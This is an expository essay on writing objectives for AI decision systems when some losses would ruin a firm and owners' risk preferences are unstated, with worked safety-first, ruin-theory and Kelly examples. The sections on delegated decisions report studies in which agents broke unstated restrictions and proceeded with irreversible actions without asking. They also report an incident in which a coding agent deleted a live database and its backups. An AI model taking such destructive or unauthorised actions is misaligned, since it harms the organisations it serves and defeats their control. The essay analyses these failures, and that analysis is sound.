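# Choosing objectives for AI-driven decisions under ruin constraints and incomplete risk preferences

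## Delegated decisions, ruin and incomplete risk preferences

An organisation that delegates a decision to a learned system, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, has to write down an objective, which states what the system should maximise and any constraints on how it may do so. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are the newest such systems. The objective is hard to write for two reasons. First, some losses, called ruin, would end the organisation, so no later gain could make up for them. Second, the owners, board members or clients who bear the losses have seldom fully stated their risk preferences, meaning how they rank gambles. Work on the problem draws on decision theory, the economics of contracts and, more recently, experiments on the systems themselves.

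### What changes when a system decides

People who decide on someone else's behalf routinely work from incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use contract economics to explain why. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes one, because drafters cannot foresee every case, working out the cases they do foresee costs money, and a court could not verify some of them. These gaps do little harm between humans, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path even if her contract never mentions vases, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will go straight through it.

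That argument predates language-model agents. These agents have learned much about law and custom from human writing, so they might supply the missing terms themselves. Three experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether they do.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, then ran every version on five models, each in four different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context). When the instructions stated the restrictions, agents finished 77.0 per cent of runs and stayed within the restrictions in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions left the restrictions out, agents finished 77.5 per cent and stayed within them in 4.7 per cent. The study's design explains part of that fall, because agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them and the test environments gave them access to forbidden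 tools. The completion rate is more telling because it barely changed, so a manager who looked only at finished work would have missed the violations. The agents also asked few questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance to only 9.4 per cent.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, come closer to risk itself. They wrote 2,208 versions of routine software-maintenance instructions and varied, among other things, whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread to shared systems and resist any undoing. Agents went ahead in 65.5 per cent of the contained cases and 64.0 per cent of the irreversible ones. Ji and colleagues suggest a reason: a missing target gives an agent something to ask about, whereas high stakes signal danger without leaving any fact to request. (Two of the three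 models were their makers' small ones, so the flatness may not carry over to the strongest systems.)

The vase story still looks too bleak as a general account. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a sensible person asked to delete old documents would leave active projects alone. The best model met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data vendor, and they kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure understates performance on ordinary requests. Models do fill in some of what people leave out, but an organisation cannot count on it, so caution that matters has to go into the objective.

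Speed and repetition make an omission from the objective more harmful. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, describes a commander under drone attack who may want to hold back for a while to give diplomacy a chance. An automatic response removes that pause, during which someone might have noticed that the rule did not fit the case. With repetition, one objective applied to a hundred decisions tilts them all the same way, whereas a hundred managers with vague instructions will err in different directions.

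Requiring final human approval helps less than one would hope. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) recalls the economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options can hold real authority while a manager keeps formal authority. For matters that contracts cannot cover, organisations have traditionally relied on rules about what nobody may do and on routines for referring exceptions to superiors. Much of the difficulty of writing an objective lies in putting such rules into a form that a system will follow.

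### Three plans for one firm

Suppose a firm holds a reserve of 50, and each year a system chooses one of three plans. Ruin means losing more than 50 in a year.

A probability distribution assigns a likelihood to each possible result. All three distributions here are normal (bell curves), so each is fully determined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures spread. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, and for a normal distribution it equals the mean.

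| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of ruin in a year | Certainty equivalent, R = 30 | R = 100 | R = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | about 3 in 100 million | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0.8% | −0.4 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| C | 15 | 50 | 9.7% | −26.7 | 2.5 | 10.8 |

A system told to maximise the year's expected value picks C, and accepts roughly one chance in ten of closing the firm.

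Most people would call that reckless, and the standard way to express their objection is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the stakeholder values it. Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, ranks a gamble with outcomes *x*ᵢ and probabilities *p*ᵢ by the sum

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

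If *u* rises ever more slowly as money increases, a loss lowers *u* more than an equal gain raises it. The stakeholder is then risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to any gamble with the same expected value. Expected value alone doesn't reflect this preference. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin tosses that both have an expected value of 4.5. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.

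A convenient utility function for money is

$$u(x) = -e^{-x/R},$$

where *R*, the risk tolerance, measures willingness to bear risk. As a rule of thumb, *R* is the stake at which someone would be about indifferent to a coin toss that wins *R* or loses half of *R*. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the stakeholder values exactly as much, and for this function and a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* it works out at *m* − *s*²/(2*R*). That formula produced the last three columns of the table. With *R* at 30 the best plan is A, with *R* at 100 it is B, and with *R* at 300 it is C. So every plan is right for some owner, and the number that picks among them is the one that the firm has not supplied.

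Paté-Cornell measures risk attitude by −*U*″/*U*′, the rate at which the utility curve bends relative to its slope. For the exponential function that ratio is 1/*R* at every level of wealth, so a firm with a reserve of 50 and a firm with a reserve of 5,000 would receive the same advice. The curve also has no break at −50, so a loss of 51 counts as only slightly worse than a loss of 49, although only the larger loss ends the firm. The formula allows an owner with *R* = 300 to run a 9.7 per cent yearly chance of ruin. This is one motive for safety-first rules, which limit the chance of disaster before gains are considered.

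Researchers also disagree about whether the curvature of a utility function should represent caution at all. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat attitude to risk as separate from the value of outcomes, and they cite the choices that the economist Maurice Allais put to people in 1953. Most people take a sure million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce both choices, whatever the utility function. The exponential function is therefore a tractable way to state a preference but probably a poor description of how people choose.

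### Why ruin differs from a large loss

Suppose the owners take out profits and cover losses at the end of each year, so that every year starts with a reserve of 50. After a loss of 40 under plan B, the firm continues to earn 10 a year on average, so four average years make up for the loss. A loss of 51 exceeds the reserve and ruins the firm, so its cost is the loss itself plus everything the firm would have earned afterwards.

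The second part can be the larger one. If yearly results are independent, the expected total over a long period equals the plan's mean yearly result times the average number of years the firm operates, counting the year in which it fails. Over thirty years, a firm on plan C operates for 9.8 years and earns about 148 on average. On plan B it operates for 26.7 years and earns about 267. Plan A almost never fails and earns 120. Plan C leads until B overtakes it in the eleventh year.

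These totals assume no risk aversion. An owner who cares only about expected money should choose C for a single year and B for thirty years, so "maximise expected value" is an incomplete instruction unless it specifies the period. A system that applies it year by year will keep choosing C.

A related literature distinguishes the average over many gamblers from the experience of one gambler over time. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that the two agree when wins and losses add up, as they do in the three plans, but differ when each round multiplies wealth. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats an example by Peters in which each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who has one win and one loss ends with 0.9 of the starting sum, and almost every individual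 path decays toward zero. No gambler in that game reaches exactly zero, so this is not ruin in the strict sense. But ruin has the same kind of effect in an additive game, because the average over many parallel firms no longer describes what will happen to one firm over time.

### Why a preference may be incomplete

Expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two gambles, the stakeholder ranks one at least as high as the other. A firm may violate this assumption in ways that look alike to an outsider but need different remedies.

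The board may have no settled view, and a test from the philosophical literature distinguishes this from indifference. Suppose the directors cannot rank A and B, and someone raises the mean of A from 4 to 4.5. If they had been indifferent, they would now prefer A. If they still cannot rank the two, they were not indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several readings of such cases. On one, there is a fact about the ranking but it is hard to find, so a system could assign probabilities to it. On the others, there is no definite ranking to find, because the ranking is vague, the options cannot be compared, or they stand in a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal. On those readings, the board will give a number if pressed, but the number may not reflect a preference it held before it was asked.

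A stakeholder may also have a view but not state it, or state it to someone who fails to pass it on. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) trace a client's wishes through a human manager to an AI system. They distinguish losses that occur when the wishes are disclosed, translated into instructions and carried out. Testing the system can find only the last kind. They also prove that if two clients with different best portfolios produce identical input, no rule that relies on that input can guarantee the best choice for both, however capable the system. They worry that the system will silently replace missing information with a default from its training. In eight simulated decisions, leaving out the client's liabilities led to two portfolios without enough ready cash. The cases are constructed, so they illustrate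 the mechanism but do not show how common it is, and the journal belongs to the first two authors' institute. Kurz and colleagues report that EU rules already bar an investment recommendation when necessary client information, including risk tolerance, is missing, while Swiss law requires the provider to warn the client that it cannot assess suitability.

Asking the client can close that kind of gap, but not the third, in which the stakeholder is a group whose members disagree. Paté-Cornell notes that a system may advise people with different utilities, or that its designers may not know who will eventually decide. Suppose one owner has *R* = 30 and another has *R* = 300. Each has a complete preference, but they rank the three plans in opposite order. Averaging the two values gives *R* = 165, which selects B, neither owner's first choice. B may be a fair compromise, but someone with the authority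 to decide has to say so. If nobody has, there is only a preference set, which contains the utility functions that fit what the stakeholders have said.

Uncertainty about the world is a separate matter. The standard deviation of plan C might really be 60, in which case its yearly chance of ruin is about 14 per cent. More data on the plan's results would settle that question, but no amount of it would reveal *R*. Paté-Cornell writes that facts are generally verifiable, whereas there is no "right" risk attitude. The theory also represents the two separately, using sets of utility functions for unsettled values and sets of probability functions for unsettled beliefs.

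Doubt about an estimate and aversion to risk are easy to confuse in practice, because both can justify the same careful choice. A system told only to be cautious might avoid plan C because it treats the estimate of 50 as unreliable or because it assumes a low *R*. As evidence accumulates, the system should drop caution that was based on a doubtful estimate but keep caution that reflects the owners' preference.

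### What different kinds of evidence can show

The limit on indistinguishable clients can be proved for every possible system, but the proof does not show how often its assumptions hold. In simulations, researchers can train agents under a chosen objective, ruin them thousands of times without real losses, and see which rule fails, but the researchers also choose the probabilities in the simulated world.

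Experiments on language models test the systems that organisations might use. Ji and colleagues kept the environment fixed and changed only the wording, so they can attribute changes in behaviour to the wording. They warn against reading their rates as a forecast of accidents, since their agents ran in simplified settings with no human confirmation. Measurements of risk preferences address the missing *R* directly, though people's choices in hypothetical gambles are weak evidence of what they do with real money.

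Deployment records have the realism that the other evidence lacks. Ji and colleagues cite an account of a 2026 incident in which a coding agent, while working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Car-rental businesses rely on PocketOS's software. Such an incident proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because nobody publishes the number of days on which an agent with the same instructions did no harm.

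## Safety-first rules and the mathematics of ruin

Unlike the exponential utility function, safety-first rules have a break at the point of ruin. The firm sets a disaster level *d*, here a yearly result of −50, and limits or minimises the chance of falling below it. The rules don't require a risk tolerance *R*, so they suit a board that has never agreed on one. But they do require other numbers, such as *d*, and the choice of plan depends on these as much as it would on *R*.

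### Three rules for one threshold

Write *X* for a plan's result over the year, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* as before. The classic rules come from A. D. Roy in 1952, Lester Telser in *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) and Shinji Kataoka in 1963. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, define all three, and in the notation used here they are:

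$$\text{Roy:}\quad \min\; P(X \le d)$$

$$\text{Telser:}\quad \max\; E(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(X \le d) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{Kataoka:}\quad \max\; q\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(X \le q) \le \alpha$$

Roy's rule needs only the disaster level. Telser's also needs α, the highest chance of disaster the firm will accept. Kataoka's needs α but no disaster level. It compares plans by a low quantile *q*, the result a plan fails to beat with probability α.

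With normal results, Roy's rule reduces to a simple ratio. The quantity (*X* − *m*)/*s* then follows the standard normal curve, so

$$P(X \le d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-m}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Since Φ rises with *z*, the lowest chance of disaster goes with the highest value of (*m* − *d*)/*s*, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the disaster level. If *d* is the return on a safe asset, this is the Sharpe ratio that investors use to grade funds. Kataoka's quantile is *m* − 2.33*s* when α is 1 per cent.

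| Plan | Mean | Roy's ratio | Yearly chance of ruin | Kataoka's quantile at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.4 | about 3 in 100 million | −19.3 |
| B | 10 | 2.4 | 0.8% | −48.2 |
| C | 15 | 1.3 | 9.7% | −101.3 |

Under Roy's rule the firm chooses A. Under Telser's rule with a 1 per cent limit it can choose A or B, and it chooses B because B has the higher mean. Under Kataoka's rule at 1 per cent it chooses A again.

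Telser's rule is sensitive to its limit. The firm would choose A at 0.5 per cent and C at 10 per cent. Kataoka's rule is stricter than its 1 per cent suggests. The firm could survive B's quantile of −48.2, but the rule has no disaster level, so A ranks above B because its quantile of −19.3 is higher. A ranks first for every α up to about 34 per cent.

Roy's rule has a different weakness, which is that it ignores gains. If the firm could suspend business for the year and earn exactly 0, the rule would select that option because it removes even plan A's 3 in 100 million chance of disaster. Doing nothing would therefore be an optimal choice for a learned system with only this rule as its objective. Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, call the problem degenerate whenever the disaster level is below what a safe asset pays. They also recall an older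 complaint that the rule cannot rank assets whose order is beyond dispute. For example, it ranks a sure gain of 1 and a sure gain of 100 equally because both have zero chance of disaster.

Setting the disaster level too high causes the opposite problem. If the firm counts any result under 20 as a disaster, every plan's mean is below that level, so Roy's ratio is negative for every plan and a wider spread improves it. The rule then picks Plan C, which has a 54 per cent chance of a result under 20. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state Roy's principle with the condition that expected final wealth be at least the disaster level, which would exclude this case. They find that without the condition, the rule can lead investors to borrow heavily in pursuit of a target. Ding and Lu prove a similar result for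 investors who may sell assets short. Once the disaster level reaches the expected return of the least variable portfolio, no finite portfolio maximises Roy's ratio, so an optimiser would keep enlarging its positions. Telser's rule also fails in the same markets, but Kataoka's still gives a finite answer if α is small enough.

All the probabilities in the table depend on the normal curve. Jansen and colleagues note that the rule originally relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

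$$P(X \le d) \le \frac{s^2}{(m-d)^2}\quad\text{for } d < m.$$

The right-hand side is one over the square of Roy's ratio, so the ranking of the plans stays the same, but the guaranteed upper bounds on the chance of disaster become 3.4 per cent for A, 17 per cent for B and 59 per cent for C. None of the plans then meets Telser's 1 per cent limit. Nearly all of plan A's apparent safety therefore comes from assuming a bell curve. The ranking can also change when results are lopsided. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) extends Roy's criterion to such cases and finds that whether an investor who follows it prefers a longer tail of gains depends on the horizon, the expected return and the disastrous rate of return.

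### How long a limit has to hold

A yearly chance of 0.8 per cent sounds small. Over *n* independent years, with the owners restoring the reserve to 50 each time, a yearly chance *p* becomes

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which for plan B is about 15 per cent over twenty years. The board that wrote "at most 1 per cent" might be surprised to learn that its system had complied. If the board meant 1 per cent over the whole twenty years, the yearly limit is about 0.05 per cent and Telser's rule selects A. So a limit on ruin has to name its horizon, as insurers' capital rules do.

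The calculation changes if the firm keeps its profits and absorbs its own losses. The simplest model of that situation is the gambler's ruin. A gambler holds *i* units and stakes one unit a round at even odds, winning with probability *p* and losing with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Let ψ be the chance that her holdings ever drop one unit below their present level. Either she loses the next round, or she wins it and must later drop by one unit twice, so

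$$\psi = q + p\,\psi^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and *q*/*p*, and ψ is the smaller of the two. In a fair or unfavourable game, ψ is 1, so she is certain to go broke eventually if her opponent's funds are unlimited. In a favourable game, losing all *i* units takes *i* one-unit drops, so the chance of ever going broke is (*q*/*p*)^*i*. With *p* = 0.55, that is 13 per cent for a gambler with 10 units and 1.8 per cent for one with 20. She can play for ever and still have a good chance of never going broke, because her winnings build up the reserve.

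Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér developed the insurance version in the first decades of the twentieth century. An insurer starts with a reserve *w* and collects premiums at a steady rate, while claims of random size arrive at random times. Ruin occurs when the reserve falls below zero. For claims without very heavy tails, and premiums that exceed expected claims, Lundberg's inequality bounds the chance that this ever happens:

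$$\psi(w) \le e^{-rw},$$

where *r* depends on the premium margin and on the distribution of claims. Take claims that follow an exponential distribution and a reserve of fifty average claims. If premiums exceed expected claims by 10 per cent, the exact chance of eventual ruin is about 1 per cent. If they exceed expected claims by 5 per cent, it is about 9 per cent. (Catastrophe claims can have tails too heavy for any positive *r* to exist, and the bound then gives no protection.)

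For independent yearly results *X*, the number *r* is the positive solution of *E*[*e*^(−*rX*)] = 1. For a normal distribution, *r* equals 2*m*/*s*². If the firm starts with 50, pays nothing out and never changes plan, its chance of ever failing is at most 1.8 per cent on plan A, 20 per cent on B and 55 per cent on C. Keeping profits helps B greatly, since a firm that resets to 50 every year on plan B will eventually fail. Over twenty years, keeping profits hurts A, because the owners no longer restore the firm to 50 after a bad year and several moderate losses can add up.

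This bound also connects a limit on ruin to the missing risk tolerance. The certainty equivalent *m* − *s*²/(2*R*) is zero when *R* = *s*²/(2*m*), which is 1/*r*. A firm that retains its results and accepts only plans with a certainty equivalent of at least zero therefore has at most an *e*^(−*w*/*R*) chance of eventual ruin. To guarantee a chance of at most 1 per cent with a reserve of 50, a board needs an *R* of about 10.9 or less. Even plan A fails this test, because its certainty equivalent reaches zero only at *R* = 12.5. A board that cannot state *R* may find it easier to state a tolerable chance of ever failing, and the formula converts one into the other, provided the model of yearly results is right.

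### Why maximising payouts can make failure certain

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti objected that the insurance model lets a company's reserve grow for ever, which is safe but not what any owner wants. He proposed that a company should instead maximise the expected value of its dividends up to the moment of ruin, counting later dividends for less than earlier ones. In a simple model where the reserve rises or falls by one unit a round, the best policy is a barrier, which means the company keeps everything until the reserve reaches a certain level and pays out everything above it.

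Suppose the company wins each round with probability 0.55 and its owners value a payment one round later at 99 per cent of the same payment now. The best barrier is then 7 units, because holding one more unit in reserve would reduce the risk of failure too little to justify making the owners wait. But the reserve can then never exceed 7, so seven losses in a row will always end the company. Such a run has the same chance of occurring in every block of seven rounds, so the company is bound to fail eventually. Starting from a full reserve, it lasts about 99 rounds on average. If it had started with the same 7 units and paid nothing out, it would have had a 75 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

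In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner extended the result to a manager who chooses among activities with different average earnings and volatility, and also decides how much to pay out. The policy that maximises expected discounted payouts leads to failure in finite time with probability one, while other policies leave a positive chance of surviving for ever. Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time nearly all the surviving firms could be ones that had not maximised profits, whereas economists had often argued that competition lets only profit-maximising firms survive.

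The result depends on the assumptions that the owners care only about expected discounted payouts, every available activity carries some risk, and nobody rescues the firm once its reserve is gone. Failure can also take a very long time. If the owners in the example value a payment one round later at 99.9 per cent of an immediate one, the best barrier rises to 28 units and the average life to nearly 15,000 rounds. The eventual failure is not a mistake by the owners' own standard. An organisation that wants to survive for the sake of its staff or clients has to include survival separately in its objective, because maximising payouts will not ensure it.

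### The Kelly stake

When a decision-maker stakes a share of wealth rather than a fixed sum, results multiply, as in the game with factors of 1.5 and 0.6. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how large the share should be for the fastest long-run growth. (KellyBench, a test in which language models manage money, takes its name from him.) Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, give the derivation. At even odds, a bettor who stakes a share *f* multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average growth per bet approaches

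$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so the Kelly stake is *f*\* = 2*p* − 1. If the true chance of winning is 55 per cent, the stake is 10 per cent of current wealth.

| Stake (true chance 55%) | Growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets | Chance of ever falling to half, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
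| 5% | 0.38% | 1.46 | 1.65 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 1.65 | 2.70 | 50% |
| 15% | 0.37% | 1.45 | 4.43 | 80% |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.99 | 7.24 | 100% |

A bettor who believes that the chance is 60 per cent, five percentage points too high, stakes 20 per cent, and her growth falls to about zero. Her average wealth over all possible runs of luck is still the highest in the table, because a few very lucky runs pull it up. Miller (2025), in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*, confuses the two measures. He describes wealth itself as a supermartingale, a process with no expected gain from one step to the next, once the stake passes the point of zero growth. That is true of the logarithm of wealth, but expected wealth still rises by 2 per cent a bet at a stake of 20 per cent. A system that maximises expected wealth therefore takes no account of the near-zero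 growth in almost every individual run.

Similar errors occur when the payoff, rather than the probability, is uncertain. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) considers a stock that multiplies or divides by 1.5 with equal chance, and a bond that pays 5 per cent. The Kelly share in the stock is about 20 per cent, but an investor who believes the factor is 3 puts in 46 per cent. By the paper's growth formula, that investor earns about 4.7 per cent a round, less than the 4.9 per cent from holding only the bond.

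Bettors commonly respond by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly share, a practice called fractional Kelly. Half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth and, as the table shows, cuts the risk of ever losing half the starting wealth from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Hakobyan and Lototsky derive such stakes by penalising the variance of growth, and they prove that any positive penalty gives a stake below Kelly's. With a 75 per cent chance of winning and a penalty weight of 1, the stake drops from 50 to about 20 per cent of wealth. Growth falls from 0.13 to 0.08 per bet, and its variance falls from 0.22 to 0.03.

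A smaller stake, like avoiding plan C, can come from doubt about an estimate or from dislike of risk. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite work by Rising and Wyner which suggests that a fractional stake under full knowledge is equivalent to a full Kelly stake on an estimate pulled back towards the safe return. In the table's example, a bettor who trusts only half of her apparent edge acts as if the chance were 52.5 per cent and stakes 5 per cent. Another bettor may be sure of the 55 per cent but stake 5 per cent because she dislikes risk. Only the doubtful bettor should move towards 10 per cent as evidence for the 55 per cent comes in. If an objective specifies only "half Kelly", a system cannot determine which reason applies, or whether such evidence should raise the stake.

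The economist Paul Samuelson objected that growth is not everyone's goal. Kelly's stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it is best for an owner with logarithmic utility. For an owner with utility −1/*W*, where *W* is wealth, the best stake in the same game is 5 per cent, whether she faces one bet or ten thousand. Defenders of Kelly reply that over a long enough run his stake almost certainly leaves a bettor richer than any other fixed share would. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson grants the superficial appeal of choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off, but points out that one cannot in general maximise both that probability and expected utility.

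The principle can even produce a circular ranking. Suppose three gambles each have three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first pays more than the second with probability 5/9, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Samuelson's objection seems right, within its limits. An owner can use Kelly's formula to find which stakes are too large for anyone who wants growth, but a cautious owner cannot use it to decide how far below the Kelly stake to go.

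### The quarrel with expected utility

Arzac (1974) shows in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that a firm that adopts Telser's rule with a fixed limit gives up expected utility theory. If the limit is 1 per cent, no gain, however large, can compensate for a 1.01 per cent chance of ruin. This violates the continuity axiom, under which some gain can always compensate for a sufficiently small increase in the chance of a bad outcome.

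The rule also violates independence, the axiom that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles should not reverse their order. Under Telser's rule at 1 per cent, the firm prefers B to A. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that events will force plan C on the firm whatever it decides. The overall chance of ruin is then about 1.3 per cent with B and about 0.5 per cent with A, so B exceeds the limit and the firm switches to A. Kataoka's rule violates the same axiom because it ranks plans by a quantile. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) notes that preferences over quantiles violate independence, but still defends them for problems that come with a floor, such as a solvency threshold.

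Arzac then asks what an owner could do who cares only about the mean and the chance of ruin but wants to respect the axioms. By a theorem of Harry Markowitz, only one form of utility function remains:

$$u(X) = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } X \ge d,\\ X - K & \text{if } X < d,\end{cases}$$

with *K* greater than zero. It is a straight line with a jump of *K* at the disaster level, and its expected value is *m* − *K* × *P*(ruin). In place of a limit, the owner states a price for ruin. For the example firm, a price below about 56 selects plan C, a price between 56 and about 730 selects B, and a higher price selects A.

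A fixed limit on the chance of ruin can lead to choices that no price *K* on ruin would justify. In one of Arzac's examples, the available portfolios have a 35, 55 and 75 per cent chance of ruin and mean wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. A coin toss between the first and third also has a 55 per cent chance of ruin, but its mean is about 1.0, so the middle portfolio is not the best choice at any *K*. An owner with a limit of 60 per cent would still choose it. Arzac shows that this cannot happen when returns are jointly normal and their means are above the survival level.

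Under the jump function, unlike the exponential one, the best plan depends on the size of the reserve. With a reserve of 5,000, none of the three plans has a meaningful chance of ruin, so the larger firm should take C. But an owner who has fallen below the threshold has a strong reason to gamble, because getting back above it is worth an extra *K*. Markowitz objected to the function for this reason. Arzac replied that such gambling may be sensible for people below subsistence, and that the typical investor is not in that position.

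Another complaint is that Roy's rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 51 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000 as equally bad, although creditors and clients may bear most of the larger loss. The lecture notes *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2013) criticise quantile hedging for also ignoring the size of losses. A quantile hedger minimises the chance that a portfolio fails to cover an obligation, which can concentrate protection on the cases that are cheap to cover and leave the rest unprotected. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated worst share of cases, does take the size of those losses into account. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) describes a compromise that Haim and Moshe Levy proposed in 2009, in which the investor maximises a weighted average of ordinary expected utility and the chance of staying above the disaster level. The paper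 uses Roy's rule alone for its own problem of completing a fixed schedule of withdrawals from savings, where only success or failure matters.

Arzac justifies a jump at the threshold by arguing that falling below the survival level forces a drastic change in how the investor lives or operates, as bankruptcy does. For the example firm, the earnings that ruin would cut off determine the size of the jump, *K*. Suppose the owners restore the reserve to 50 each year and want the highest expected total over thirty years. Then *K* in each year equals the expected earnings of the remaining years. *K* exceeds 56 until five years remain, so the firm should follow plan B for twenty-five years and plan C for the last five. Its expected total is about 277, compared with 267 if it follows B throughout.

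This defence supports a jump only where the threshold is real. If a bank would lend the firm 1 to cover a loss of 51, the firm survives at −51, and the jump at −50 shrinks to the cost of the loan. The defence also supports a penalty for ruin that changes with the firm's prospects, whereas a limit of 1 per cent stays fixed. But a board can agree on a fixed limit, and an auditor can check it against a stated model, without anyone having to put a value on the firm's survival.

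## Constraints, penalties and priorities in an objective

Once a board has fixed a disaster level, it has to decide how to include ruin in the objective. It can subtract a penalty for the chance of ruin from expected gains. It can cap that chance and maximise gains under the cap, as Telser's rule does. Or it can give survival strict priority, so that gains only decide between plans that are equally safe. These objectives lead the example firm to different plans.

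| Situation | Penalty, L = 100 | Limit of 1% | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | B | B | A |
| Plan B's standard deviation is 30, not 25 | B | A | A |
| Plan C's mean is 25, not 15 | C | B | A |
| The reserve is 15, not 50 | A | no plan qualifies | A |

The penalty column maximises *m* − *L* × *P*(ruin), where *L* corresponds to Arzac's price *K*. In the second row, B's chance of ruin is really 2.3 per cent, so the penalty takes 2.3 off its mean instead of 0.8. B still leads with 7.7, against 5.3 for C and 4 for A. The limit rules B out, so the firm gives up an average of 6 a year to avoid a 2.3 per cent risk of ruin. That is sensible if survival is worth more than 264 (6 divided by B's chance of ruin) and wasteful if it is worth 100. In the third row, a richer plan C has a high enough mean to outweigh the penalty for its 6.7 per cent chance of ruin, whereas no gain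 could make up for that risk under the limit.

Neither the penalty nor the limit has to be very exact. Plan B is best for any penalty between 56 and 732 and for any limit between 0.8 and 9.7 per cent, roughly a twelvefold range in each case. But a limit of 1 per cent is near the bottom of its range. B meets that limit only if its standard deviation is below 25.8, and few firms know their volatility to within 3 per cent.

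### The price that a limit implies

A limit contains a price of ruin even if the board never stated one. To see it, let the firm choose its plan by lottery, so that chances of ruin between those of the three plans become available. The firm maximises its mean *m* subject to a chance of ruin *p* of at most α. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the quantity to maximise:

$$m - \lambda\,(p - \alpha).$$

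For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the term λα is constant, so maximising this expression is the same as applying a penalty of *L* = λ. The multiplier for a given risk limit is the one at which the penalised choice has exactly the allowed risk. It equals the extra mean the firm could earn per unit of extra permitted risk.

With a limit of 1 per cent, the best lottery gives B with 98 per cent probability and C with 2 per cent. Relaxing the limit to 1.1 per cent would allow slightly more of C and raise the mean by 0.056, so the price of ruin is 56. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the best lottery mixes A and B, and the price is 732. Halving the limit multiplies the implied price by thirteen, which a board would be unlikely to guess from the two percentages. The firm could expect to earn about 277 over thirty years, so for an owner with that horizon, the 1 per cent limit sets the price of ruin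 far too low and the 0.5 per cent limit sets it far too high.

The implied price also changes with the estimates. If B's standard deviation is 30, the same 1 per cent limit implies a price of 264. A penalty therefore keeps the price fixed while the chance of ruin varies, whereas a limit holds the chance of ruin steady while the price varies. A board that prefers limits can still ask for the multiplier and reconsider the limit if the price looks absurd.

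### Chance constraints

Charnes and Cooper began the general theory of such limits in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), while working on industrial planning over time. A chance constraint requires that a bad event have at most a stated probability. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) studies when a problem with such constraints has an equivalent without random elements. If the result is normally distributed and the limit is 1 per cent, the equivalent constraint is that Kataoka's quantile must be at least −50. Plan B satisfies this constraint, with a quantile of −48.2.

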